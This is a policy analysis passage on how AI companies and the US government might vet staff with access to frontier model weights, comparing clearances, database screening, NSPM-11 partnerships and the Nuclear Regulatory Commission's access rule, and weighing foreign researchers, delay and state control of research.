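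In June the SL5 Task Force described two paths. The first is a formal partnership that would use government investigators and decision-makers. The task force expects this path to give the strongest assurance, but it would require the government's agreement and possibly a new law. Under the second, a company would apply the Sensitivity Levels itself without asking anyone's permission.

The paths also have different schedules for rechecking people. Under a partnership, the government's reinvestigation rules replace the task force's schedule of 13 to 18 months, so a custodian on this stronger path would update the long form only every five years. The government's continuous checks probably make up for the longer gap, but a company could also keep its own yearly interviews.

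### What each route would let a company learn

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, describes three ways for the government to check AI staff. They are a clearance, a tailored check without a clearance, and a simple database screening. The first two match the options that Gekker and colleagues later proposed. The table also includes general warnings about recruiters and the existing route through classified contracts.

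| Route | What the company learns | Whom it could cover | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance through a classified contract | Whether the government considers the person eligible | US citizens, with rare exceptions, who need classified information for the contract | A government sponsor; compliance with federal rules for classified work |
| Clearance without a contract | The same | US citizens whose work the government considers to be of national interest | A government decision to extend clearances to private work |
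| Tailored check | Findings on chosen risks, such as links to foreign intelligence | Possibly foreign nationals too | New legal authority and a new programme |
| Database screening | Pass or fail for each type of concern | People whose names the company submits | An agency to run it; the company hands over names |
| Warnings about recruiters | Methods and perhaps names used by foreign services | Nobody individually | The company reports what it finds |

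Today, a company can get security clearances for its staff only through classified contracts. This route is poorly suited to protecting model weights, because the federal rule on eCFR covers only classified information and a company's commercial weights are not classified. If the government classified them, every custodian would need a clearance, but the company could no longer sell the model freely or let its foreign researchers work on it.

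Database screening requires much less. The company sends an agency the names of people seeking sensitive roles, and the agency checks them for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. Port workers already go through a similar check. High-risk chemical plants used to screen staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, and Mitch and colleagues report that this identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a scheme can therefore find people whom employers would have missed. This is weaker evidence that it would catch spies, who may not be on any government list.

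How much a government check helps depends on how many of the agents are in the government's files. In the earlier example of 40 custodians heavily targeted by a state, each has a one in 40 chance of being an agent and company screening catches half of the agents, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one remains. If a government check then caught half of the agents the company had missed, the chance would fall to about 22 percent. If it caught only one in five, the chance would be about 33 percent. These rates are invented. The government may also know nothing about an agent prepared well enough to pass the company's interviews.

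General warnings would help a company interpret its own evidence, though they would not settle any individual case. Mitch and colleagues describe a process in which intelligence agencies write an unclassified version of a warning, a lead agency passes it to AI companies, and the companies report back what they find, even if that is nothing. Their example is a phishing campaign. Agencies could use the same process to share the name of a fake consultancy that a foreign intelligence service uses to approach engineers. A company could then look for that name among the foreign contacts its staff had disclosed.

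Congress could make several of these routes possible at once with a new statute. Just Security proposes a narrow one that would override California's disclosure requirements and similar state laws only for defined sensitive AI roles. A broader statute could let government investigators check people for private employers, or oblige companies to vet their staff.

### What the June 2026 memorandum offers

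The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, moved the government closer to the partnership approach. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

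The memorandum says the agencies "may" help with vetting, so they are free to offer no help. It doesn't specify which employees they would check, what they would tell the company or who would pay. It also operates within existing law and available funds. If Mitch and colleagues are right that tailored checks need new legal authority, a presidential memorandum cannot supply it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* also describes the effort as voluntary.

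Mitch and colleagues had already compared four ways of governing AI security, including this kind of voluntary collaboration. It scored lowest both for the security it achieves and for the likelihood that companies comply, though it also burdens companies least. The developers most willing to accept help may be those that already take insider threats seriously.

No vetting scheme under the memorandum seems to have become public by mid-November 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new government process for advanced AI remained confidential, and agencies would have good reason not to announce whose staff they were checking.

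Congress has addressed the subject in the Intelligence Authorization Act, the bill that sets policy for the intelligence agencies. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, describes a provision for an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft and espionage. The playbook's topics would include model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, and the director of national intelligence would consult AI developers. ClearanceJobs gives the example of a hypothetical government programme that builds AI in a highly secure environment. Staff on such a programme could get clearances in the usual way, so the playbook might do little for a private company's custodians. It would also be guidance, which gives investigators no new powers.

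### What companies did in the meantime

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He was a Saudi citizen and a permanent US resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and OpenAI has dismissed him.

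If the allegations are true, the case shows a gap in relying on security clearances. A permanent resident normally can't hold one, so a scheme limited to cleared citizens would either have kept him out of sensitive work or left him unchecked in an ordinary engineering job. A tailored check could have covered him, but a check at hiring would not have found a contact that began later. Requiring staff to report foreign contacts and monitoring what they search for would have been more likely to detect it.

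Companies have been hiring people from the intelligence agencies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 employees for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reports that most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 and that demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

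A former intelligence officer hired by an AI company can recognise an intelligence service's attempt to recruit an employee and run a better interview, but cannot search their old agency's files. Such hiring may make government vetting harder, because some of the people who leave for AI companies are the ones an agency would need to do the vetting.

### How nuclear plants vet their staff

Private companies run most US nuclear power plants and vet the people who work in them, under rules that the federal government writes and enforces. This arrangement falls between the task force's two paths, and Nevo had cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a precedent for AI. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US compliance regimes, including the NRC's, in areas ranging from hospital records to payment cards. They found that the government tends to lead where a security failure could endanger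 the public. A nuclear plant, for example, needs an NRC licence to operate.

The NRC's access rule, 10 CFR 73.56, applies to anyone who will enter a nuclear plant's protected areas without an escort. The person consents to the check, discloses their history and takes a psychological assessment. The operator verifies their identity, looks into past jobs, credit and criminal records, and asks others about their character. An official at the operating company weighs the results and decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable.

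The operator can see federal criminal records, which most private employers cannot search freely. It sends the person's fingerprints to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI, and then receives the results. Before refusing access because of those records, the operator must show them to the person, who can correct mistakes. Someone who is refused can also ask for a review.

Vetting continues after the person starts work. The operator trains staff to notice and report worrying behaviour, supervisors review each person every year, and the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for certain sensitive jobs. A separate NRC rule requires drug and alcohol testing.

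### Would the nuclear model work for AI?

Several features of the NRC's rule would carry over easily to AI. Both the NRC and the SL5 Task Force require vetting for unescorted access. Under the NRC's rule, the company investigates its own staff, as it would on the task force's private path. The NRC's rule also covers people who could affect a plant's safety or security electronically, on site or remotely. An AI rule written this way would resolve the doubt about who counts as having unescorted access to a Weight Enclave, because it would include engineers who send code in from another building, but it would also cover many more people.

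The nuclear rule does not require citizenship. Operators check a foreign national's immigration status and then assess the person much like anyone else. An AI company could adopt that rule and keep its foreign researchers, which it could not do if it required clearances.

One weakness of private vetting is that a company judges people it badly wants to hire. Federal inspection would help with this too, because an inspector could review past decisions and ask why the company had overlooked a warning sign. The company would make those decisions knowing that an inspector could later question them.

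The nuclear access rule is a poorer match for the threat that most worries the SL5 Task Force, a recruited researcher with a clean record and a convincing career. The NRC wants to keep out people who might sabotage a reactor, and criminal records, credit reports and psychological tests are reasonable tools for that. Such a researcher could pass all of these checks. To catch one, an AI version of the rule would need to check intelligence records as well as the FBI's criminal records, and the nuclear rule provides no model for that.

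The NRC's authority also depends on the licence, and AI developers need no licence to train a model. Mitch and colleagues sketch a possible substitute in which Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register and submit security plans, and inspectors could impose fines or suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues propose no vetting rules, so the institute would have to write them.

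For years an industry body ran voluntary standards for the power grid, and some electricity companies did not fully follow them. The body asked for the legal power to enforce them, which Congress granted in 2005. The standards were in place long before they were enforced, which suggests that AI companies could agree on vetting rules now and leave until later the decision on whether to make them compulsory.

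Mitch and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. They could not tell which regimes produce the best security, because too little data is public. Their 17 interviews, from early 2025, included relatively few current employees of AI companies. They also point out that past failures in nuclear power have shown how the public can be harmed, while frontier AI has little such precedent.

### Who would control research?

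The main objection to government vetting is that it lets the state decide who may work on the most advanced AI. A researcher rejected by one private company can still apply to others, but if every frontier developer used the same federal screening, one bad result could exclude the researcher from all of them. If the result were only pass or fail, the researcher would not learn the reason.

Officials might also use vetting for purposes other than catching spies. Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had proposed barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the proposal out of a June executive order. If a screening system already existed, a later administration could achieve something similar by changing the screening criteria.

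Vetting staff through classified contracts would also make their clearances depend on the company's relations with the government. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. A company that fell out with the government over military use of its models could lose its contracts, and its staff's clearances with them, at a time when it might most need protection from foreign spies.

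These risks grow with the number of people the government vets. Screening 40 custodians at each company would leave nearly all AI research outside the government's reach, but requiring federal approval for everyone who writes research code would bring much more of it within reach.

### Foreign researchers, delay and past failures

The clearance routes would exclude people the industry relies on. Just Security cites MacroPolo's finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had undergraduate degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the researchers educated in China, 72 percent now work at US institutions. The figures do not show how many have become US citizens, but they suggest that a citizens-only rule would affect the largest group of foreign-trained researchers most.

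Delay is a weaker objection to government vetting than it once was. Mitch and colleagues warn that DCSA, the agency that does most federal background investigations, has a substantial backlog, but the May 2025 news report they cite is about a 24 percent fall in that backlog. In June 2026, DCSA said AI was cutting some background check work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is the agency's account of its own programme, and AI will not speed up interviews with references abroad by much. But the AI industry would add little to the queue. Ten companies with 40 custodians each would need 400 investigations, less than 0.1 percent of the 725,000 cases waiting in 2018.

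The government's record on vetting is a more serious problem. Its investigators cleared Kendall Myers while he was spying for Cuba, and attackers based in China stole millions of its vetting files. Files on the custodians of AI model weights would be another target.

Agencies can also run out of money or authority. Investigative staff for the US health privacy law fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. The legal authority for the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce their watchlist screening. An AI company that had closed its own vetting team and relied on the government would be exposed if Congress let a similar programme lapse.

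This is a good reason to add government checks to private vetting rather than replace it. The company would still collect disclosures, interview people and monitor its systems, and would send the government only the names of people with direct access to the weights. Just Security suggests that the government could keep its intelligence to itself and give the company a recommendation about access. That would protect sources and avoid much of the conflict with California's disclosure rules.

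It would also leave the company with a warning that it can't examine and that the employee can't answer. If agents are rare, most flagged people will be innocent, so dismissing them would usually be a mistake. The company could instead keep the person away from the weights and let them continue research through a restricted interface while an official outside the agency that issued the warning reviews the file. A custodian would lose some access and perhaps some standing, but would keep their job and could still be cleared.
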